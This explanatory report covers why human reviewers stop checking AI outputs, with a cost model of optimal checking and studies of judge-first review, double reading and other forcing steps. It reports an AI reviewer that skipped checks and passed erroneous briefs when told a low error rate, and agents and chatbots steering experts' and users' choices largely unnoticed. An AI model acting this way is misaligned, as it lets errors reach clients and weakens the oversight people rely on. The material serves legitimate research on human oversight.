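# Keeping human reviewers of AI systems alert: hidden recommendations, review quotas and rewards for finding errors

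## Why people stop checking AI that is usually right

Many organisations let an AI system draft a document, sort a case or carry out an action on the condition that a human reviewer looks at the result. The reviewer approves, corrects or rejects the output before or after it takes effect. Governments rely on this arrangement, known as a "human in the loop". The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of AI in high-risk fields such as medicine. The arrangement protects people only if the reviewer finds the mistakes. When an AI system is right nearly every time, reviewers tend to check less and may approve outputs they have barely examined.

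Organisations can use several techniques to keep people checking. Judge-first review withholds the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. A review cap limits how many items one person may review, how fast, or for how long. A review minimum requires a set amount of full checking or unaided work. Planted errors are known errors added to the stream of items to test reviewers and keep them alert. An error bounty pays a reward for each valid error found. Whether any of these helps depends on why people stopped checking.

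### One missed error and its possible causes

This invented example uses a task from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026). Each morning an AI system drafts a one-page brief giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and an analyst must approve it before it goes to a client. In the first week the analyst compares every figure with the companies' filings and finds no errors. By the fourth week the analyst checks only two or three of the nine figures, and by the tenth only reads the page for sense before approving it. The first sixty briefs are all correct. The sixty-first gives one company's net income for the year to date instead of for the quarter. The number is plausible, the sentence around it reads well, and the analyst approves the brief in under a minute.

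The wrong figure is now an escaped error, one that passed review and took effect. The obvious explanation is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Trusting a pocket calculator is not complacent, because its errors are too rare to justify checking. Whether the analyst was complacent depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how much harm a wrong figure does. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found complacency where other tasks competed with monitoring for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

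Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. It differs from complacency, though Parasuraman and Manzey thought the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. A complacent analyst does not open the filing, while a biased one opens it, sees two net income figures, and settles on the one in the draft because the AI system selected it. Spending more time on the filing may not correct this. Skill does not reliably protect against it either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

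Anchoring is the pull that a first number or opinion has on later ones, and it happens without AI too. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article in the German trade press, traces the idea to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974. Experience does little to prevent anchoring. In an experiment that The Transmitter recounts, researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years in the job, but they drifted toward those prices as much as undergraduates did. Though the students admitted that the price had influenced them, the agents largely denied it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who sees the system's answer first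 could drift toward it even while distrusting the system.

People detect less the longer they spend on a monotonous watching task, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It has long been a problem in industrial control rooms, where designers automated the work and left a person to watch. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), argued that such automation can enlarge the human operator's problems instead of removing them. In a passage highlighted by a later blog post, *Ironies of automation* (2020), Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 work for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, and somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Mitchell and colleagues restate another of Bainbridge's ironies: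 as the system does more, the operator loses skill and understanding of the situation, and so is least ready when it matters most.

The prevalence effect might explain the analyst's lapse. This is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported for visual searches in 2005. The vigilance decrement does not explain the lapse, because each brief takes minutes and a day passes between them. Taking a break does not reduce the prevalence effect, because a rested reviewer still sees almost no errors. A reviewer who faces fewer errors may miss a greater proportion of them but still let fewer through in total.

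Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many routine requests for approval that they start approving them without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and ask permission along the way. Reviewing one brief a day would hardly cause it. A programmer who answers a permission prompt every minute is more likely to develop it, and would gain more from fewer prompts than from a more accurate agent.

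### Counting what a reviewer catches

Judging a reviewer requires three rates. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that contain an error that matters before review. The detection rate is the share of those outputs that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. For example, a hypothetical reviewer might handle 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 5%, and have a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4%.

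| | Output has an error | Output is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Reviewer approves | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewer misses 10 of the 50 faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 sound ones. That is a false alarm rate of only 4%, but because there are so many more sound outputs than faulty ones, almost half of the 78 rejections are mistakes. A reviewer whose objections turn out to be wrong half the time may well start to raise fewer of them.

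A reviewer who approves all 1,000 outputs unread makes the right decision 950 times. The careful reviewer makes it 952 times (40 rejections plus 912 approvals), so overall accuracy barely separates the two. The rate of overrides (decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation) does separate them, since the careful reviewer overrode the system 78 times and the careless one never did. But a manager can easily mistake the absence of overrides for a sign that the AI is excellent and the operation is running smoothly. Neither reviewer learns about the errors they missed unless someone audits the approvals or a client complains.

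### How much checking pays

Complacency means checking too little, so identifying it requires a standard for how much checking is enough. Lijo, an independent researcher, bases one on the mathematics of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

A reviewer receives an AI draft that contains an error with probability q. If an error is there, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average. The chance of having found it after V minutes of checking is

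1 − exp(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds the error 63% of the time after five minutes of checking, 86% after ten and 98% after twenty, so each extra minute adds less than the one before.

An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, which is more than R. Leaving aside the time spent instructing the AI system and waiting for it, the expected cost of a draft in minutes is therefore

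V + q·R·[1 − exp(−V/κ)] + q·c·exp(−V/κ).

After V minutes, one more minute of checking lowers the expected cost of errors by q·(c − R)/κ · exp(−V/κ). The reviewer should carry on until this saving has fallen to exactly one minute, because from there on a minute of checking saves less than a minute. Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ · ln(q/q†), with q† = κ/(c − R).

The threshold q† is the error rate at which the first minute of checking is only just worthwhile. When the AI's error rate q is below q†, the best choice is not to check at all.

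Lijo's example sets κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. Then q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. Putting different error rates into the formulas gives this:

| Error rate q | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
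| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

The last column of the table hardly changes. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate q†, however good the AI system is. A better system saves the reviewer time but leaves the client's risk unchanged, until the system is so good that nobody should check it. Meanwhile, the detection rate falls from 92% to 15%. To an outside observer, this looks just like the prevalence effect or complacency, even though the imaginary reviewer in the table does everything right. A falling detection rate is therefore not enough to prove complacency without also knowing the error rate and the stakes.

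A smaller κ does improve quality. If the AI system attaches the source of each figure and this cuts the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† and the number of escaped errors both halve.

### Two reviewers who do not check

The formula assumes that the reviewer counts all c minutes, though Lijo remarks that somebody else often spends them. Suppose the reviewer spends only 60 of the 600 minutes, and colleagues and the client spend the rest. Then q† = 5/(60 − 10) = 10%, so at an error rate of 5% this reviewer's best checking time is zero.

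Skipping the check loses this reviewer an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per draft. The 8.9 minutes of checking that would suit the organisation takes nearly 10 minutes of the reviewer's time once repairs and remaining errors are included. Counting everyone's time, each draft takes 30 minutes without checking and about 14 with it. Over 1,000 drafts, skipping the check lets through 50 errors instead of eight or nine and loses the organisation some 260 hours. The reviewer in this example knows the error rate and stops checking because it takes more of their own time than it saves, not because they are tired or trust the machine too much.

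A false belief can have the same result. Lijo considers a reviewer who takes the error rate to be q/m when it is really q. With m = 10, the reviewer thinks the AI system ten times as reliable as it is. Such a reviewer checks for κ·ln m fewer minutes and lets through m times as many errors. Compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate, the expected loss per draft, with the later cost of errors included, is

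κ·(m − 1 − ln m).

For κ = 5 and m = 10, the clock shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but the full account shows 33.5 minutes lost. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake and thinks the system is ten times worse than it is loses only 7 minutes per draft, so it is better to err on the side of suspicion.

The loss formula holds only while the over-trusting reviewer still does some checking, which in this example requires a true error rate above 8.5%. At a true rate of 5%, a reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% does not check at all and loses 15.6 minutes per draft. The loss is the same for the reviewer who bears only 60 minutes of the time lost to a missed error, because that reviewer doesn't check either. An organisation that looks only at approvals could not tell the two apart. Publishing the true error rate would correct the over-trusting reviewer's estimate, but the other reviewer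 already knows the rate.

People easily come to over-trust an AI system after a long run without errors. The analyst's sixty sound briefs are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if the analyst had fully checked every one, they would rule out only error rates above 4.9%, at 95% confidence, and a system with an error rate of 2% would produce such a run about three times in ten. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts, all without errors, to show that the error rate is no higher than 0.85%. The briefs that the analyst approved unread do not count toward that number.

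### What the model assumes, and its test on AI reviewers

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that detection follows the exponential curve above, and that a repaired draft is sound. The reviewer minimises expected minutes and decides the checking time in advance instead of stopping at the first problem. There are no false alarms, so nothing in the model corresponds to the 38 wrongly rejected outputs in the earlier table. With two other detection curves, the logarithmic formula no longer holds, but in 11 of 12 comparisons the over-trusting reviewer was still faster and let through more errors. In the twelfth there was no strict difference.

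The assumption that κ is constant is harder to accept for human reviewers. Because of the vigilance decrement, κ may fall during a shift, so an error may take longer to find after four hours than at the start. A reviewer with automation bias can also look straight at a wrong figure and accept it, whereas the exponential curve implies that a reviewer given enough time will find any error.

The only test so far used AI reviewers, not people. Lijo had one of Anthropic's Claude models review briefs of nine figures, using a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, 30%, it made lookups in all 40 reviews and missed no wrong figures. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, the model made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs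 went out with errors. Warning the model to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

That supports the claim about over-trust. The results fit less well with the formula's prediction that checking time shrinks gradually as the error rate falls. Across truthfully stated error rates, the model checked either none of the figures or all nine in 96% of reviews. Lijo collected no data on people, so the formula is best used to distinguish the causes, not to predict how many minutes a human reviewer will spend checking.

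### How far experts followed AI advice in 2026

Two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave physicians the evidence they needed to find out that an AI system was wrong. In the first, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI label marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision to treat or not, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

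The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "high" and 56% of those labeled "low". At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians treated 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 and 47, though the correct rating was zero.

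Part of the problem may be that the physicians' own treatment decisions produced misleading evidence for the labels. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, a physician would see about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients recover, only because fewer "low" patients got a drug that worked. Anyone who compared the groups without accounting for treatment would have taken the difference as support for the labels. Similarly, a reviewer who seldom checks an AI's output will seldom find errors, and can mistake this for evidence that the AI is reliable.

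Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been sensible to defer to the system, since they had never heard of the disease, had no patient histories and were not told whether anyone had validated it. This is a better excuse for their early decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing results for 60 patients. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' rating of the system's reliability nor their general attitude to AI significantly predicted whom they treated. If that holds for other work, a questionnaire about trust will not identify the reviewers who have stopped checking.

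*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, used questions with no single right answer. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced four analytical choices, each between two defensible options. One choice, listed in Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the agent made an honest case for that option.

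Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some would have chosen that side anyway. If 72% of choices followed the agent and the other 28% matched it half the time, the total would be 86%, and 72% is also the study's estimate of the agent's effect. Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

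Anchoring probably explains much of why participants followed the agent. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the participant took one in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But hearing the agent first doesn't explain all of it, because participants who already had an opinion switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

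The 86% is not a rate of missed errors, because both options were defensible. An audit would have found nothing wrong with following the agent, and a busy expert could reasonably let it choose. The researchers had also told the agent to argue for one side, and the participants knew the method but not the subject. On the final recommendation, to expand the programme or end it, the agent's direct effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Still, an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of trial runs, so ordinary users also encounter an agent that favours particular options. When they handed work to the agent, the 50 participants mostly did not keep the decisions that mattered, contrary to the usual assumption about experts with which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins. Their written reasons would not have revealed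 this.

Expertise may still help when it leads people to spend more time checking. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but produced invalid solutions more often. The experts were more likely to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the task up and examine what the agent had done. The sample is small, but in the model's terms the experts chose a larger V.

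### The term that each technique changes

A review minimum sets V directly, because reviewers must check a required share of cases whether or not they think it worthwhile. If the minimum requires them to do some cases unaided, it affects κ instead, and more slowly, by maintaining the skill that lets them find errors quickly. A cap on speed allows a larger V. A reviewer who may approve only six drafts an hour has ten minutes for each, though the cap doesn't require them to spend that time checking. A cap on hours keeps κ from rising as attention fades.

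Judge-first review keeps V above zero because the reviewer must work on the case before seeing the AI's answer. It is a kind of cognitive forcing, the general term for interface steps that make people think before accepting advice. The formula assumes that a reviewer who looks at an error will recognise it, but anchoring and automation bias make recognition less likely. Judge-first review may help most here, because an answer the reviewer has not yet seen cannot influence their judgment.

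Planted errors raise q, the share of the reviewer's items that are faulty. They also correct the reviewer's belief about q, if the reviewer treats them as a guide to how often the AI system really fails. If missed plants count against the reviewer, they also raise the reviewer's own share of c.

An error bounty adds to c − R, the reviewer's gain from finding an error. For the reviewer who bears 60 of the 600 minutes, a reward worth more than 50 minutes of working time would bring q† below 5% and make some checking worthwhile. Lowering q† to the organisation's 0.85% would take a reward worth 540 minutes, or nine hours' pay, for every error found.

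## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

In judge-first review, the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's answer. In the earlier example, the analyst would open the three companies' filings and an empty form instead of a finished brief. Once the analyst had typed in nine figures, the software would show the AI system's nine beside them and mark any that differed. On the sixty-first morning, the two net income figures would have differed, revealing the error before the brief went out. Because the analyst has to repeat the whole task the AI has done, an organisation may reserve the procedure for selected cases.

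### The procedure

The reviewer first sees the evidence without anything that reveals the AI's opinion of it. Hiding the recommendation may not be enough, because the reviewer can guess it if the software sorts scans by the AI's suspicion score or outlines part of an image.

The reviewer then records an answer in the same form as the AI's, such as a category, a figure or a probability, so that software can compare the two. Adding a confidence rating and a brief reason takes a little longer but helps whoever has to settle a disagreement. The software locks the entry and notes the time. Reviewers can still change their minds, but the software saves any change as a second entry and keeps the first. Without the lock, a reviewer could type anything to see the AI's answer and then overwrite the entry.

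If the two answers agree, the case closes, although both may be wrong. If they differ, the organisation needs a rule for deciding. It can let the reviewer reconsider and give a reason for the final choice. It can ask a second person to decide, preferably without saying which answer came from the AI system. Or it can let the more cautious answer stand until someone checks further.

The log records the reviewer's first and final answers, the AI's answer, the times, the name of whoever made the final decision and, if it becomes known, the correct answer. Unlike a plain record of approvals, this log lets an organisation work out how accurate its reviewers are alone, how often they disagree with the AI, how often they change their answer to match the AI's, and how often they are right to change it.

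Researchers use the same sequence to measure how far people depend on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, and 20 used a sequential protocol, which typically records a person's answer before and after the advice. This shows who changed their mind, but to test whether judging first helps, researchers also need a group that sees the AI's answer immediately.

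### Requests, delays and second readers

Some designs delay the AI's answer without requiring reviewers to record their own first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested two of them alongside judge-first review. In one, reviewers must click a button to see the answer. The reasoning is that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. In the other, reviewers wait 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processes the case, which gives them time to form a view. Both take less effort than judge-first review but are easier to defeat, since reviewers can click the button immediately or ignore the case during the wait. Neither records a reviewer's initial answer to compare with the AI's.

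Independent double reading is more demanding because two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles any disagreement. Breast-screening programmes in Britain and elsewhere in Europe have two people read each mammogram, and many send disagreements to a third reader. Some centres let the second reader see the first one's opinion, which reintroduces anchoring.

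An organisation can have two people check the AI's output in this way, or it can treat the AI as one of the two readers. The choice matters more than it may seem. If everyone involved has the earlier reviewer's detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 4%, and makes mistakes independently, the arrangements compare like this over 1,000 outputs:

| Arrangement | Errors caught, of 50 | Sound outputs rejected, of 950 | Human readings |
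|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 38 | 1,000 |
| One reviewer judges first; a second person settles disagreements with the AI | 32 | 2 | 1,078 |
| Two reviewers judge separately; a third settles disagreements between them | 45 | 4 | 2,089 |

Adding a second person to settle disagreements with the AI nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets through more errors, because an error now escapes if either person misses it. Double reading, in which two people check the same work and a third settles their disagreements, reduces both false alarms and missed errors but takes twice the labour. The two readers both catch 32 of the 50 errors, both miss two, and disagree on the other 16, of which the third person catches about 13. Real gains would be smaller, because a wrong figure that looks plausible to one reader will tend to look plausible to another.

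### What a disagreement is worth

Recording a judgment first keeps the AI's answer from anchoring that judgment and also makes disagreements visible. Reviewers may never think of a different answer if they read the AI's first, but they cannot overlook a conflict once they have committed to their own. Buçinca and colleagues also expected people to read the AI's explanation more carefully out of curiosity about why it disagreed with them.

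A disagreement does not reveal who is wrong, though. Let d be the chance that the reviewer's own answer contradicts the AI's when the AI is wrong, and f the chance that it does so when the AI is right. With an error rate of q, the share of disagreements in which the AI is the one at fault is

q·d / [q·d + (1 − q)·f].

For the reviewer in the table, with q = 5%, d = 80% and f = 4%, the AI is at fault in 51% of disagreements. The share is lower in yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who gets 80% of them right alone has d = 80% but f = 20%, so the AI is at fault in only 17% of disagreements, or 4% if its error rate falls to 1%. A reviewer who knows this and has no other evidence does best to accept the AI's answer every time, and the final answers are then the same as if the reviewer had never judged. Judging first helps when a disagreement leads the reviewer to seek new evidence, such as from a source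 document, a repeated calculation or a colleague.

A reviewer who can only guess has d = f = 50%, and the formula then returns q. The disagreement carries no information whatever.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a situation close to this one. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely each answer was, then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always correct; the actual rate was 75%. After adjusting the slider, they did about 20 minutes of online research and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

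The published averages imply that participants began by giving the correct answer a probability of about 54%, barely better than chance. They ended with 74% of answers right, or 73% if they had GPT-4's research questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Copying GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. Participants moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but their research still made them more confident in its wrong answers, often because they had found nothing that contradicted those answers. Experts thought that on average only 39% of the research questions would lead a layperson toward the correct answer. Both groups judged first, so the experiment doesn't compare judge-first review with an alternative, but it does show that a recorded first judgment is of little use when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to make one.

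An earlier experiment by the same team had a similar result. In it, 192 people could talk freely to an older model, GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% right, while the people who consulted it got 69% right. When people were shown the model's arguments for both possible answers, they got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were right less often. This would make sense if participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Judging first encourages reviewers to use the same strategy, which works only while they can answer some questions better than the AI.

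Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, object that reviewers who judge first become anchored to their own answer instead of the AI's. The reviewer and the AI analyse the case separately, so the reviewer has to make sense of the AI's answer afterwards. Holmberg and colleagues propose having the AI ask questions or present evidence during the analysis instead. That may suit a diagnosis or a plan, but the log would lack the independent first answer that makes it useful.

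A reviewer's first answer may also become less independent over time. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical classification task kept making its errors when they later worked without it. A reviewer who has seen thousands of the AI's answers could make the same mistakes before seeing its next answer, and the software would record this as agreement.

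### Meals and X-rays

The study by Buçinca and colleagues is the usual evidence that forcing people to think reduces over-reliance. Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the questions. On the others, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

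Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The rest used one of three forcing designs: the button, the 30-second wait, or judge-first review, in which they made both choices unaided and could then revise them. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions in each.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
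|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people working without AI still did far better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not support preferring judge-first review to a button or a pause. Forcing also did not improve overall performance.

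The forcing groups probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. This five-point gap may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lead people to reject five good suggestions for each bad one it kept them from accepting. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad suggestion did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

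Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale against 2.64. Their average wish to use the system again fell only from 3.78 to 3.62, which was not statistically significant. The dislike was clearer among people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. They also gained the most. With forcing, the share of them who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one commentator who thinks professionals in medicine or law may tolerate such friction but expects users to abandon demanding systems in routine work. Much AI review is routine work in a professional setting, so it is unclear which prediction applies.

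In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays. The radiologists saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after entering provisional answers. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less and found its assessments less helpful, according to the summary in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on anchoring. They agreed with it less whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at telling its good advice from its bad. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

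### An AI system that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, using a system that malfunctioned during use. Hospitals rely on physicians to notice such failures, which can follow a technical fault, a cyberattack or a change in the patients the system is used for.

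The 48 participants listened through headphones to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, correctly identifying 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones.

Every participant heard 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves and made one wrong in the first block, four in the second, five in the third and all ten in the last. In the last block, they also gave participants another sign of trouble by showing the sound wave of a different recording from the one playing in the headphones.

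Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation, heard the recording as often as they liked, classified it and rated their confidence. The judge-first group heard the recording, classified it and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation. They could then replay the recording before giving a final classification and a second confidence rating. Participants in both groups completed these steps without learning whether they had been right.

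Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There, the judge-first group gave 125 right answers out of 240 (52%), while the group that saw the AI first gave 155 (65%). The judge-first physicians' unaided first answers stayed about as accurate from one block to the next, so they had not become worse at listening. From the second block on, participants' accuracy with the AI was below that unaided level. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

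The study is much stronger evidence that judge-first review failed to protect these physicians from a broken system than that judging first does harm, which it does not establish. Scores varied widely within each group, and a standard calculation from the published figures gives the 13-point gap a 95% interval from about 2 points in favour of judge-first review to 27 points against it. The two groups' scores changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but their overall scores were about the same, which suggests that the judge-first group did slightly better in the earlier blocks.

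After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did, eight of them in the judge-first group. The judge-first physicians became less confident in their own first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Their confidence had dropped significantly by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI.

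It was reasonable for the physicians to doubt themselves in each case. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time unaided and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. By the formula above, the AI should be at fault in only one disagreement in nine. The mistake is judging each disagreement separately. If the AI were 96% accurate, this physician should disagree with it in about 27% of cases. In the last block the physician would disagree with it in 75%, and a physician who counted disagreements could notice the difference within ten recordings.

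Software can count how often reviewers disagree with the AI. The final answers alone would have been enough to detect the total failure in the last block, since the two groups overrode the AI in 65% and 52% of cases. A log of first answers should be more sensitive to a milder fault, because it also includes disagreements that reviewers later withdraw. The paper recommends that hospitals and developers monitor such systems, because they can see patterns that a physician treating one patient at a time cannot.

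The experiment has other limits. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no access to vital signs or to the patient. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which mattered more. Real systems tend to fail less abruptly. Physicians on a ward are also tired and short of time, which probably makes a fault harder to notice.

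In the first block, when the AI was 90% accurate, the participants lowered accuracy to 81%. They improved accuracy when the AI performed poorly. Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not solve the problem in either case.

### Other forcing steps that disappointed

Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing steps with 373 people who received biased AI recommendations on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the steps reduced the effect of the bias, and the failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. Bias may be an especially hard case, because a reviewer who shares the AI's prejudice about which patients are dangerous will agree with it even when judging first.

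Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them toward particular choices. Without any warning, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. People who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that writing a response helped.

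A forcing step can work if reviewers have to answer the right question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if one of its steps were different, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two questions gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to designing such steps.

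None of these steps is known to have required people to record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. In the chatbot and writing experiments, people responded to something the AI had already produced, so its answer could have anchored their judgment. These results are evidence against the idea that any added thinking helps, but they are weaker evidence about judging first.

### Why the results differ

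The favourable and unfavourable findings conflict less than they appear to. Buçinca and colleagues found an improvement when the AI was wrong but none overall, and Schlicker and colleagues also found none overall. People who had judged first resisted wrong advice about meals but gave in to wrong advice about heart sounds, and this difference needs explaining.

The most likely explanation is that meal photographs were easier to check than heart murmurs. The AI's mistake about a meal was to overlook a food in the photograph, which a reviewer could confirm by looking again. A physician who replays a faint murmur hears the same ambiguous sound. Reviewing a financial brief is closer to the meal task, because the reviewer can look up the quarter's net income in a filing. If so, judge-first review should work best where reviewers can settle a disagreement with a decisive check, and worst where they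 can only go back to their own impression.

Reviewers' skill also matters, and so does how they think it compares with the AI's. The freelancers who answered the legal and surgical questions had good reason to think GPT-4 knew more than they did. The physicians were skilled, but the 96% figure made their skill look inferior. An organisation that tells reviewers how accurate the AI was in validation should also tell them how accurate they are themselves, and that the AI's accuracy may have changed since.

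Research has hardly examined how reviewers behave after using judge-first review many times. Participants answered 12 scored questions about meals with each design, and classified 40 heart sounds. A reviewer who uses judge-first review every day for a year may learn to enter "normal" after two seconds just to see the AI's answer. This habit would leave very short times and a run of identical first answers in the log, but someone would have to check the log to notice them.

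The result also depends heavily on who settles disagreements between the reviewer and the AI. Reviewers who settle them themselves may abandon a correct first answer, just as the causal-inference experts in Anthropic's experiment often abandoned an opinion when the agent disagreed. Sending disagreements to someone else keeps the first reviewer from changing a correct answer, though the earlier table shows that the second person may also reject it. That person needs time, evidence and preferably more skill than the first reviewer.

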